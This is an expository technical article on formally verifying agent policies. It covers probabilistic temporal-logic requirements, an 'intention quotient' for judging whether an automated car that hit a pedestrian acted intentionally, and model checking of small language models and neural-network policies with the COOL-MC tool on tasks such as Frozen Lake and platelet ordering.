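The formula permits much more than intended. Its condition applies only to a drone that flies over the playground in at least 75% of runs, so a drone that does so in 74% of runs satisfies the formula even if it never visits the checkpoint. If a coin favoured the reward-optimal policy three to one, the drone would fly over the playground in about 74% of runs and have a utility of about 134, well above that of the chosen policy. The condition should have been P>0.25[F playground] to require the checkpoint of every drone that doesn't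 avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. Avoiding the playground with that probability means reaching it with probability at most 0.25, and it is easy to use 0.75 for both by mistake.

Even with the corrected number, the formula compares two overall probabilities and doesn't connect the events within a run. A drone could visit the checkpoint after the playground, when the inspection is too late. Or it could skip the checkpoint in one run out of ten and fly over the playground in exactly those runs. A better formula uses the "weak until" operator, W, which Ohlmann and colleagues use for safety requirements. A run satisfies "a W b" if a holds until b does, or if a holds forever. The requirement

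P≥0.75[not playground W checkpoint]

means that in at least 75% of runs, the drone stays away from the playground unless it has already been to the checkpoint.

The checkpoint route has low utility partly because of how the drone is modelled. Its policy is memoryless, so it behaves the same way in a cell whether or not it has passed the inspection. It therefore can't go to the checkpoint and then turn back to take the quick northern route. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the checkpoint policy would be better if the drone could do this. The modeller can allow it by adding one bit to the state that records whether the drone has visited the checkpoint.

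### What the drone ought to do after something goes wrong

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates another obligation. If an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full but doesn't, it ought to order more medicine. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that standard deontic logic can't express this. In that logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and a world with an empty cabinet isn't ideal even after the agent orders more medicine. We need a way to rank imperfect situations.

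*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) ranks them by giving each obligation a weight, so that violating both is always worse than violating only the first. In EAU, the ranking comes from the reward. Every state of an MDP has optimal actions, even a state the agent should have avoided, so a program can work out the agent's obligations from that state.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this on the drone with a high reward at the checkpoint. With this reward, the drone has a strategic obligation to reach the checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. They checked whether, if it slips north towards the playground, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 so that it can try again. They forced the drone to move north, ran the usual check from the cell where it ended up, and found that it did have this obligation. This shows that the reward favours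 a second attempt at the checkpoint over carrying on to the hospital.

But the slip doesn't really violate the first obligation, which concerns a probability. A drone that reaches the checkpoint with probability 0.7 meets that obligation even though the wind sometimes blows it north. So the researchers checked how the drone ought to recover from bad luck, not from a violation.

To find a real violation, we have to look at the agent's choices. Suppose the hospital robot has to reach the ward with probability at least 0.8. If it goes "long" and gets stuck in the side corridor, it was unlucky. If it goes "short", its best achievable probability of reaching the ward drops from 0.9 to 0.7. A robot that doesn't randomise therefore violates the requirement if it goes "short" on its first move, even if it then reaches the ward. A robot that randomises may go "short" on its first move and still meet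 the requirement, for example if it goes "short" with probability 4/9 at each visit. To tell whether it meets the requirement, we would have to know its policy or see enough runs to estimate how often it goes "short".

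## A car hits a pedestrian: measuring evidence of intention

An investigator who knows an agent's policy can ask about more than a preset threshold. Suppose an automated car has hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The investigator has the car's policy and a record of the moments before the collision, and wants to know whether the car acted towards hitting the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) use a model checker to answer this in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. They consider it plausible that manufacturers should face a stricter standard when their agents harm people intentionally than when they do so negligently or by accident.

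Investigators could easily find out what some older AI systems intended, because programmers had written the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions into its code. A car trained by reinforcement learning has no such record, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues examine only what the policy does. They use "intention" narrowly, to mean the set of states that an agent plans to reach. On their conference poster, they give two conditions for evidence of intention. The agent must come close to maximising the probability of the event, and it must have been able to behave otherwise.

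### Agency and the intention quotient

The analysis starts with an agent that knows its environment perfectly. The agent's policy shows evidence of intentional behaviour towards an event if the policy reaches that event with probability Pmax.

This definition is too strict for real agents, which are rarely optimal. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that revises the study, lists three reasons why an agent may fall short of Pmax for something it was trained to reach. Its training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or its training environment may have differed slightly from the one in the model.

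The definition is also too broad. In the side corridor, the hospital robot has only one action, so every policy attains Pmax and would count as intending to reach the ward.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore compute two numbers for each state. The scope of agency is the difference that the agent's choices can make:

scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

The intention quotient locates the agent's own reachability probability, P, between the two extremes:

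intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The intention quotient is 0 for a policy that makes the event as unlikely as possible and 1 for a policy that makes it as likely as possible. At s0, the hospital robot has an agency of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Its probability of reaching the ward is 0.7 + 0.2w, where w is the probability that it leaves through the side corridor, so its intention quotient for the ward is w. "Always short" has a quotient of 0, "long once, then short" has 0.8, and "always long" has 1.

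The quotient is a threshold check on a different scale. If we subtract Pmin from both sides of P ≥ p and divide by the agency, which must be above 0, we get

P≥p[F g] holds exactly when the intention quotient ≥ (p − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

For the hospital's threshold of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A threshold is informative exactly when this number is above 0 and at most 1. Conversely, a required quotient of 0.75 at s0 corresponds to a threshold of 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.85. A required quotient of 0.75 gives an informative threshold in every state where the agent has any agency, whereas a fixed threshold may be informative in one state and trivial in another.

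The quotient can be high even when the agency is tiny. If Pmin is 0.500 and Pmax is 0.501, a policy at the maximum has a quotient of 1, although it raises the event's probability by only 0.001 over a policy at the minimum. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore don't reach a verdict from the quotient alone.

The thesis also shows that the agency for avoiding an event equals the agency for reaching it, and that the quotient for avoiding it is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it. A robot that always goes "long" has a quotient of 1 for reaching the ward. Every run ends with the robot either at the ward or stuck, so its quotient for getting stuck is 0.

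### From one state to a sequence of states

A record of a collision is a trace, a sequence of states that ends in the collision. The agency of a trace is the average agency of its states. Its intention quotient is the average of the states' intention quotients, weighted by agency, so states where the agent could change little have less effect on the result.

The weights cancel the denominators of the quotients, which leaves

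quotient of a trace = Σ (P − Pmin) / Σ (Pmax − Pmin)

where both sums run over the states of the trace. This form avoids a gap in the original definition. Where agency is 0, the quotient of a state is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Every trace that ends in the event contains at least one such state, because the probability of reaching the event is already 1 there under any policy. In the sums, these states contribute nothing. The quotient of the trace is undefined only if the agent had no agency anywhere, and the method then correctly returns no verdict, because the agency is too low.

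Agency at a state covers everything the agent can still change from there, including through later choices. In the earlier example, the agent reaches a state t with probability 0.9 and there chooses between a slow action that always succeeds and a fast one that succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent has no choice at the start, yet its agency there is 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, close to the 0.2 at t. If it takes the fast action, its quotient is 0 in both states, but these zeros are a single piece of evidence because they come from the same decision.

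With an agency threshold and two quotient thresholds, the method gives one of three verdicts on a trace:

- If agency is high enough and the quotient is at or above the upper threshold, there is evidence of intentional behaviour.
- If agency is high enough and the quotient is at or below the lower threshold, there is evidence of non-intentional behaviour.
- If agency is too low or the quotient lies between the two thresholds, there is not enough evidence.

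With averaging, a late change of behaviour may count for little. The thesis illustrates this with an imaginary agent that acts towards an event in nearly every state, especially those with high agency, and turns away only in the last state. Cano Córdoba judges that change too late to exonerate the agent.

The thesis also defines commitment, which many theories of intention treat as essential. An agent is committed to an event along a trace if, from some point on, its quotient stays high in every state where the event is still possible but not yet almost certain. But every agent meets the definition as printed on every trace that ends in a collision. We can choose the last state as the starting point, and since the collision has already happened there, the definition requires nothing of the agent. An investigator would have to fix an earlier starting point for the definition to exclude any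 agent.

### The collision

In the case study, a car drives along a road with a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks its view of a pedestrian, part of the road is slippery, and the car hits the pedestrian as they cross.

The MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. A state contains the positions of the car and the pedestrian in whole metres, the car's speed and the features of the scene. The road is 60 metres long, and the car's top speed is 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. At each step, the car can brake, accelerate or coast. Braking and accelerating normally change its speed by 1 or 2 metres per second at random, but on the slippery stretch they may have no effect. The pedestrian moves randomly by at most a metre per step, and is more likely to use the crosswalk and keep out of the car's way.

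The researchers computed Pmin, Pmax and the car's own probability with the model checker that Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues built on Storm and presented in *TEMPEST* (2021). They set the quotient thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 and the agency threshold at 0.5.

The printed definition of a collision probably contains a mistake. It counts a state as a collision if the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* within 5 metres across it. Under this definition, a car could collide with a pedestrian 60 metres away. The intended word seems to be "and", although the conference version of *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* and the 2025 thesis also have "or". The results fit "and" much better. With "or", any car that drove past the pedestrian would count as colliding, and a cautious driver could hardly have got the low quotient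 the study reports. Even with "and", the definition includes near misses, because a pedestrian 5 metres to the side of the car counts as hit.

On the original trace, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its agency was 0.18. Multiplying the two shows that the car's probability of a collision was on average 0.13 above the lowest possible value and 0.05 below the highest. The policy was close to the most dangerous one available, but on a slippery road with a hidden pedestrian, the most careful policy would not have been much safer. The verdict was "not enough evidence". The low agency was sufficient for this verdict, though the quotient also fell just short of 0.75.

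### Changing the scene

When a trace is inconclusive, the method adds similar traces and averages over all of them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe three ways to produce them. An expert can ask questions such as "What if the road had been dry?" and translate each into a trace. A program can vary selected features of the state within set ranges. Or it can search for traces that stay close to the original under a measure of distance between states, although such distances take a lot of computation and are hard to explain to a user.

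They used the second way and varied these features:

| Feature | Original scene | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch (m) | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| End of the slippery stretch (m) | 45 | 35 to 55 |
| Slipperiness (1 = not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's disregard for the car (0 = fully cautious) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | yes | yes or no |

The thesis explains the procedure better than the original 2023 paper. The paper calls the features that the program varies "integral", and these include the car's speed and position as well as the state of the road. In the thesis, "integral" features make up the sequence of events, such as positions and speeds, and the program keeps them fixed. It varies the "peripheral" features, such as the puddle and the truck, which don't change during the event. Each new trace therefore has the same sequence of events under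 slightly different conditions. It must also be possible, meaning that at every step some action could have led to the next state, and it must end in a collision.

The program added five scenes at a time. These are the averages over five runs for the original car:

| Traces, including the original | Quotient | Agency | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
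| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, the agency reached its threshold, and the verdict changed to evidence of intentional behaviour. The quotient had been above its threshold of 0.75 since the first batch.

Agency depends on the scene and the comparison policies, not on the car's own policy, so the investigator can raise it by choosing different scenes. According to the thesis, it is highest where the road is least slippery and the truck is gone. The figures in the table imply that average agency rose from about 0.36 for the first five new scenes to about 0.57 for each later batch. The batches should have had similar averages if the scenes were drawn uniformly from the ranges, as the researchers say they were. The researchers mention that an investigator may favour traces with high agency, which might explain the increase, but they don't say they did so here.

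The added scenes also don't change what was possible in the original scene, where the agency is still 0.18. The verdict is about how the policy behaves in similar scenes, and it is good evidence that the car would also have hit the pedestrian on a dry road, where it could easily have stopped. But it doesn't show that a better policy would have prevented this collision. From the positions in the trace, switching to the safest comparison policy would have lowered the probability of a collision by only about 0.13 on average. An investigation into whether the car's policy caused the harm would need that figure as well as the verdict.

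### Three drivers

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then ran the same analysis on three policies:

| Driver | Traces | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The opportunistic driver is the car from the original analysis. According to the thesis, its designers programmed it to get to the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The reckless driver goes as fast as it can and ignores the pedestrian. The three policies were almost impossible to tell apart on the original trace, but they differed clearly in a single scene with high agency.

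The reckless driver's quotient settled at about 0.53, and the program stopped at its limit of 100 traces. More scenes wouldn't have helped, since agency was already high enough. The verdict's name, "not enough evidence", is misleading here because there is plenty of evidence, and it shows a driver halfway between the two extremes. The thesis likewise proposes reading a middling quotient as a sign of negligence or recklessness.

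That reading doesn't always work, because a reckless driver's quotient depends on how much more dangerous a deliberate attack would have been. Suppose that driving at full speed leads to a collision with probability 0.7, and the most careful driving with probability 0.05. If a driver who aimed at the pedestrian would hit them with probability 1, the reckless driver's quotient is 0.65/0.95 ≈ 0.68, and there is no verdict. If the pedestrian could often dodge, so that even the best-aimed attack succeeded with probability 0.75, the quotient is 0.65/0.70 ≈ 0.93, and the verdict is evidence of intention. The reckless driver has the same policy and the same probability of a collision in both cases, so a high quotient doesn't show whether the collision was the driver's aim or a side effect of driving fast.

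The three verdicts match what the researchers built the drivers to do. This is a useful first test but an easy one, because the researchers wrote both the policies and the original trace by hand. The thesis says that the experiment only demonstrates the method, and that a thorough validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements of whether different agents acted intentionally. The experiment also does not include an agent that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, the kind of agent the researchers designed the method for.

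The comparison is also limited because all the traces repeat the same positions and speeds and end in the same collision. A cautious driver might never have got into those positions, so its quotient of 0.14 describes what it would do if it took over a car already in a dangerous position. The thesis also suggests that an intentionally harmful driver would differ most from a reckless one in states where the pedestrian is still far from crossing, because the harmful driver would wait for the pedestrian to become vulnerable. A trace of the last moments before a collision may contain few such states.

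The definition of the quotient does not require this restriction, since the quotient is also defined for states from which the car went on to pass safely. If the car had met a thousand other pedestrians and slowed down for nearly all of them, those encounters would be relevant evidence, but the rule for generating traces excludes them. The thesis partly relaxes the restriction by extending both measures to any set of states, such as all states within a certain distance of a collision.

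### Which policies to compare with

Pmin and Pmax are the minimum and maximum probabilities over a set of policies that the investigator chooses, and the verdict may depend on that choice. For the hospital robot at s0, without the option of waiting, "always short" has a quotient of 0 for reaching the ward and an agency of 0.2. Allowing policies that wait forever lowers Pmin from 0.7 to 0, which raises the quotient of "always short" to 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and its agency to 0.9. The robot's behavior is unchanged, but under the thresholds from the car study it now shows evidence of intending to reach the ward.

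Both answers are reasonable. The robot makes little effort to reach the ward compared with one that takes the safer route, but considerable effort compared with one that stands still. The quotient has a clear meaning only once we say which alternatives we are comparing the robot with.

In the car example, Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They argue that a comparison with unrealistically slow cars would be unfair. The safest policy is not to drive, and including it would make any moving car look more dangerous. Their rule is sensible but incomplete. As stated, it forbids stopping but not driving at 1 metre per second, so Pmin may still come from a policy much slower than other road users would tolerate.

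They placed no similar limit on the dangerous side, where Pmax may come from a policy that drives at the pedestrian. They need to include such policies because they are looking for a driver who intends to hit somebody. Including them also makes ordinary bad driving look mild by comparison. If the comparison included only drivers that a traffic court would normally see, Pmax would be lower and the reckless driver's quotient higher. An investigator interested in negligence might prefer that set.

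*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) measures intention without a comparison set, as the agent's probability of fulfilling a desire that an observer has proposed. The method estimates this probability from observations of the agent, so it doesn't need access to the agent's policy. But without Pmin and Pmax, a high probability may come from the situation instead of the agent. The hospital robot in the side corridor would have an intention of 0.9 to reach the ward, even though it has nothing left to decide.

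### Where to set the thresholds

The thesis calls the values 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5 "reasonable arbitrary choices". Small changes to them would have altered the analysis. With an upper quotient threshold of 0.7 and an agency threshold of 0.15, the original trace alone would have been enough for a verdict of intention. With an upper threshold of 0.9, the opportunistic driver would have remained undecided at 21 traces.

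Including the collision state in the average agency affects the result. The trace on the poster has six states. If the last is the collision itself, as the definition requires, its agency of 0 lowers the average by a sixth. Without that state, the average agency after 11 traces would have been about 0.53 instead of 0.44, and the program would have reached its verdict two batches earlier.

Cano Córdoba replies that the thresholds should depend on the application, and that all stakeholders should ideally agree on them beforehand. They could also be higher for a criminal conviction, which requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", than for a civil case. Agreeing beforehand would at least stop an investigator from choosing thresholds to fit the desired verdict. The comparison policies and the ranges for new scenes affect the result just as much, so stakeholders should agree on those beforehand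 too.

The link to standards of proof is looser than it sounds. A quotient of 0.75 means that the policy's probability of a collision is three quarters of the way from the lowest possible value to the highest, not that there is a 75% probability that the car intended the collision. To work out the probability of intention, we would need to know how often intentional, reckless and careful agents have such quotients, and nobody has collected those data.

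Researchers have not settled on a standard measure since. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, write that users still lack a standardised way to detect how far a system functions like an intentional actor. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average score places the system in one of five levels, with the highest starting at 3.6. Their thresholds are provisional too, and they haven't yet validated the test. The test also rates a system's general capacity to pursue goals rather than its intention in a particular incident, so a highly rated car might still have hit the pedestrian by accident.

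### What the car believed

An agent that intends an event must believe that its actions will help bring it about. The policy doesn't show whether the agent believes this, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge this as an intrinsic limitation. They therefore claim to find evidence of intentional behaviour, not intention itself. The thesis adds that an agent acting at random could also produce such evidence by chance.

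It gives the example of a car whose camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so the car accelerates to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. The method would find evidence that the car speeds intentionally in slow zones, but inspecting its internal beliefs might show that it is trying to drive exactly at the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that, for other road users, the fault is functionally equivalent to intentional speeding, because it is systematic and the car behaves as an intentionally harmful car would.

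A policy in an MDP can depend on everything in the state, including the pedestrian's position. Unless the model hides this position while the truck blocks the driver's view, the comparison policies can brake for a pedestrian no real driver could see. Pmin would then be too low, and the car would seem to have had more agency than it did.

The method also needs an accurate model of the whole scene. Cano Córdoba and colleagues concede that such models are often unavailable, but expect realistic simulators and "digital twins" (detailed virtual copies of real systems) to make them more common. The agent must be represented as a policy in that model. If it is a neural network, somebody first has to translate its behaviour into such a policy, at least for the relevant states. When exact probabilities would take too much computation, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest estimating them from simulated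 runs, which is less precise.

The model represents the pedestrian's behavior as random, although a real pedestrian makes decisions. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect the analysis of the car as long as the probabilities are accurate. That is a fair reply for a single car, but it doesn't cover two automated cars that each adapt to the other. The researchers leave shared intentions and responsibility within groups to future work.

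The reply about functional equivalence is harder to accept, because the researchers wanted to use the method to hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents harm people intentionally. The reply is right that a pedestrian in the slow zone faces the same danger whether the camera or the car's reward is at fault. But a manufacturer that overlooked a faulty camera was negligent at most, while one that rewarded its cars for speeding was more than careless, and we can't tell from the policy alone which of them built the car.

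## Language models as decision-makers in small simulated tasks

Cano Córdoba and colleagues wrote their drivers' policies by hand. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning and a language model used as an agent exist only as neural networks, without a list of the action each takes in every state. A program can build that list by querying the network for its action in one state at a time.

### Building the chain from answers

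*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that builds the Markov chain for a trained network's policy and passes it to the model checker Storm. The tool gives the network the initial state and reads off the chosen action. It then adds every state that may follow, with the probabilities from the MDP, and repeats the procedure for each new state until none are left. The chain therefore includes only states that the policy can reach. The tool uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so the network's design doesn't matter.

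Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended the tool to language models. Here the program needs two more parts: an encoder that turns the state into a prompt, and a parser that turns the answer back into an action. The policy is

action = parser(language model(prompt(state)))

If the parser finds no valid action in the answer, it uses a default or reports an error. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the researchers fixed the random seed to get the same answer to the same prompt every time.

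Storm's result therefore applies to the combination of language model, prompt, parser and seed. Rewording the prompt creates a new policy, which requires building the chain again.

### Five small models and three tasks

The researchers tested five open language models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The first task was to drive a taxi without running out of fuel. The second was Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal and has to avoid holes. In the third, a trader had to increase its capital without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome, with the number of states in the chain in brackets:

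| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Lake: falls in | Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n e4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the language models generally did worse than the networks trained for each task. The researchers wanted to show that the check is feasible and didn't try to find the best prompts. The language models were small even for 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

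Several of the zeros are weak evidence. The taxi is supposed to carry passengers, but the prompt mentions only the fuel and the gas station and offers four moves with no way to pick anyone up, so a zero in that column shows nothing about deliveries. The trained network's zero is stronger evidence, because the 2022 study reports a taxi policy with a chain of the same size that also completes two jobs with probability 1. The parser may also have contributed to DeepSeek-R1's zero. Two of the model's answers were faulty in a chain of only six states, so the default action may have determined the taxi's move in a third of the states.

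In the stock market task, the trader starts with some money and no stocks, so a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt. The study doesn't report the probability of reaching the target capital, which we would need to tell caution from inactivity.

### The model that never fell in

On Frozen Lake we can work out what the best score means. The grid is:

| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
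| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (goal) |

The agent moves in the direction it chooses about a third of the time. Otherwise it slips in one of the two directions at right angles to that one, each equally likely. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

Mistral's probability of falling in is 0, compared with 0.18 for the trained network, but its chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions. A policy that always answers "up" would produce a chain of the same size. From square 0, the agent stays put or slips to 1. From 1, it ends up at 0, 1 or 2, and from 2, at 1, 2 or 3. From 3, it stays put or slips back to 2. That makes 4 states and 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 transitions.

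Only a policy of answering "up" in all four squares of the top row is certain to avoid the holes. Squares 1 and 3 have a hole directly below them, so any other answer there might drop the agent in. Below square 2 is square 6, which has a hole on either side, and every move from 6 risks falling into one of them. The agent could also leave the top row through square 4. There, only "left" avoids the hole at 5, but the agent may end up at 8, where only "up" avoids the hole at 12. From 8 it may slip to 9, where only "down" is safe, then reach 10, where only "left" is safe, and from there slip up to 6. Mistral must therefore have answered "up" in every square of the top row.

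The task in the prompt was to maximize the chance of reaching square 15. Mistral's policy never reaches it, so it fails P≥p[F goal] for every p above 0.

The trained network falls in with probability 0.18, and since its runs end with probability 1, it reaches the goal with probability 0.82. By the same reasoning as before, a run under a memoryless policy can go on forever only if the policy chooses "up" in all four top squares. The network can't be doing that, because it starts in one of those squares and sometimes falls in. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives 0.822 as the maximum over all policies, so the network's result is optimal to two decimal places.

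A few simple policies put the scores in perspective:

| Policy | Falls in | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always "up" (Mistral) | 0 | 0 |
| Always "left" | 1 | 0 |
| Always "right" | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| A random direction each time | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Llama's row matches "always right" in probability, number of states (17) and number of transitions (38). The other three models did only slightly better than random moves.

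The intention quotient would be as misleading here as it can be for the reckless driver. At the start, Pmin for falling in is 0 and Pmax is 1, so Llama's quotient is 0.97 and its agency is 1. Under the car study's thresholds, these values would be evidence that Llama was trying to fall in. It is more likely that Llama answers "right" everywhere.

### A cap on harm needs a floor under success

Mistral's pass is informative in the sense used so far, since nearly every other policy would have failed a cap of 0. It tells us exactly what the policy does, which is nothing useful. As with the hospital robot that waits forever, the designer also needs a lower bound on success:

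P≤0.2[F water] and P≥0.8[F goal]

The trained network passes both. Mistral passes the first and fails the second, and the other four fail both.

Tightening the cap instead would make things worse. If the designer required only P≤0.1[F water], the only deterministic memoryless policy to pass would be "always up", which never leaves the top row. Under every other such policy, all runs end at the goal or in the water, and the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.822, so the probability of falling in is at least 0.178.

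The cap and the lower bound also have to be achievable together. With a cap of 0.1, the best an agent can do is choose at random at the start, following the best policy with probability 0.1/0.178 = 0.56 and staying in the top row otherwise. It then reaches the goal with probability 0.56 × 0.822 = 0.46, so no policy meets both a cap of 0.1 and a lower bound of 0.8.

### Newer models

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used Storm to check the answers of language models that explain other agents' decisions. They asked three models about seven small MDPs, including Frozen Lake and a stock market. Some questions were about actions, such as which is best or worst in a given state, and others were about the state itself, such as how likely the agent is to succeed from there. On questions chosen to be hard, Qwen3.5 got 85% right,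 Gemma 4 31B got 70%, and Gemma 3 1B got 43%, while random answers got 51%.

They warn that a model which names the best action correctly may still fail to reach the goal when it has to act. Mistral's policy is an example. Their test accepts an action as best if taking it once, and acting optimally afterwards, still gives the highest probability of success. "Up" meets this condition in every square of the lake's top row, because the agent can always drift back to square 0 and set off from there without lowering its chance of success. Mistral would therefore have passed the test in every square it visited. The hospital robot's "wait" action has the same flaw.

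*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes methods that check a policy one step at a time from methods that check it over several steps. On the lake, a policy can pass the first kind of check in every state it reaches and still fail the second completely.

Gross gave two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a different job. Instead of choosing moves, they had to write a small neural network that chooses them, by typing out all its weights as numbers. This is possible because simple rules translate directly into weights. If relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, then for any whole number f,

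relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c, and 0 if it isn't. A network can combine such switches into rules like "if the fuel is low, drive to the gas station". The prompt contained the code of the MDP, the requirement and the shape of the network. COOL-MC then built the chain for the finished network.

In all 18 runs, on Frozen Lake, a taxi task and a stock market, the first network that the pipeline accepted achieved the highest possible probability of success. On Frozen Lake this probability was 0.822, compared with at most 0.04 for the small models of 2025. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer models were given the whole MDP and could plan a complete policy, while the older ones had to give one move at a time. Gross also can't rule out that the newer models' training data included these well-known benchmarks.

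The taxi task in this study includes passengers. All six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job check couldn't have revealed these failures because its runs stop at the second delivery.

He then added a safety requirement, that the taxi must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until it has done both jobs:

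P≥1[not (passenger and fuel < 4) until two jobs done]

This formula both limits harm and requires success, since a taxi that parks forever never completes the jobs. Four of the six earlier networks happened to meet the requirement, and the other two met it with probability 0. When the prompt included the requirement, all six new runs produced a network that satisfied it.

One of these runs shows why it matters to check the whole chain. The language model's first network met the requirement with probability 1, but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. After receiving a list of its mistakes, the model corrected most of them and raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Many of the earlier mistakes were in states that the taxi never visited, whereas the taxi always reached a state where the corrected network chose wrongly. After feedback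 from the model checker, the language model repaired the network in one round.

### Ordering platelets

Once an analyst has the chain, they can also change the policy and measure the effect. Gross (2026) did this in *COOL-MC*, a study named after the tool, for a network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for only about five days, so some expire if the bank orders too many, but patients may go without if it orders too few.

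The MDP follows an earlier model of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state includes the day of the week, the pending order and the number of units in stock at each age. On weekdays the policy orders up to 30 units, as long as they fit in the store, and then chance determines the day's demand. In training, the penalty for a missing unit was five times the penalty for an expired one.

Each day takes two steps in the MDP, one for the order and one for the demand. Within 200 steps, or 100 days, the trained policy runs out of platelets with probability 0.029 and fills the store with probability 0.0105. Meeting one cap can make the other harder to meet. For example, a bank that never orders never has a full store, but it soon runs out of platelets.

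The trained policy would meet a requirement that the probability of running out be at most 0.05. But the lowest achievable probability is about 3 in 10 billion, so nearly all of the risk comes from the policy rather than from demand. This doesn't mean the policy was badly trained, because its training also penalised waste. The lowest achievable probability of a full store is 0, which a bank can reach by ordering nothing, so the two minimums don't prove that one policy could achieve both.

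Gross also computed the probability that the stock stays at 5 units or more until it runs out. This was 0.015, about half of the total. In the other half, the stock first falls below 5, which would give the staff some warning.

To find out which information the policy uses, Gross cut off one input of the network at a time and rebuilt the chain. Cutting off the number of freshest units raised the probability of running out more than elevenfold, to about 0.33, and cutting off the number of next freshest raised it to about 0.29. Cutting off the pending order had no effect. Every order in this MDP arrives before the next decision, so by then the pending order adds no information to the stock figures, and any policy could do without it. This is a simpler explanation than Gross's suggestion that the policy has learned to manage with the stock figures alone.

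In another experiment, he replaced every order of 14 units with one of 6. This changed the decision in 11.8% of the reachable states, yet the probability of running out fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287. He infers that the policy places these orders when there is already enough stock. The share of states doesn't measure how often a decision comes up, so the orders may also occur in states that the bank rarely visits. Another possibility is that the policy makes up the difference the next day.

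Another paper called *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the COOL-MC tool to bridge maintenance, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to intensive care. In the sepsis study, a single input was the most important in 93.4% of states, and removing it reduced the patients' probability of survival more than removing any other input did.

Such findings describe one network. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to copy the same optimal policy. Some produced identical Markov chains but relied on different inputs. No requirement on the chain can distinguish these networks, although they may behave differently if the environment changes. They found that combining networks could make the agent more robust to such changes than using a single one.

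### Memory, randomness and cost

The construction uses one answer per state, so the prompt can't include what happened earlier, although many language-model agents are given their history. A modeller could add the history to the state, but each move on the lake has up to three outcomes, so ten moves can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories, compared with 11 squares when the history is left out.

Random answers are a smaller problem in theory, because if we know how likely each action is, we can average over the actions, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) does for policies that choose at random. Ollama, the program Gross and colleagues used to run their language models, didn't give them these probabilities in 2025. We could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but Storm would then be calculating with estimates. With a fixed seed,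 the check covers only one of the policies that the model might follow in ordinary use.

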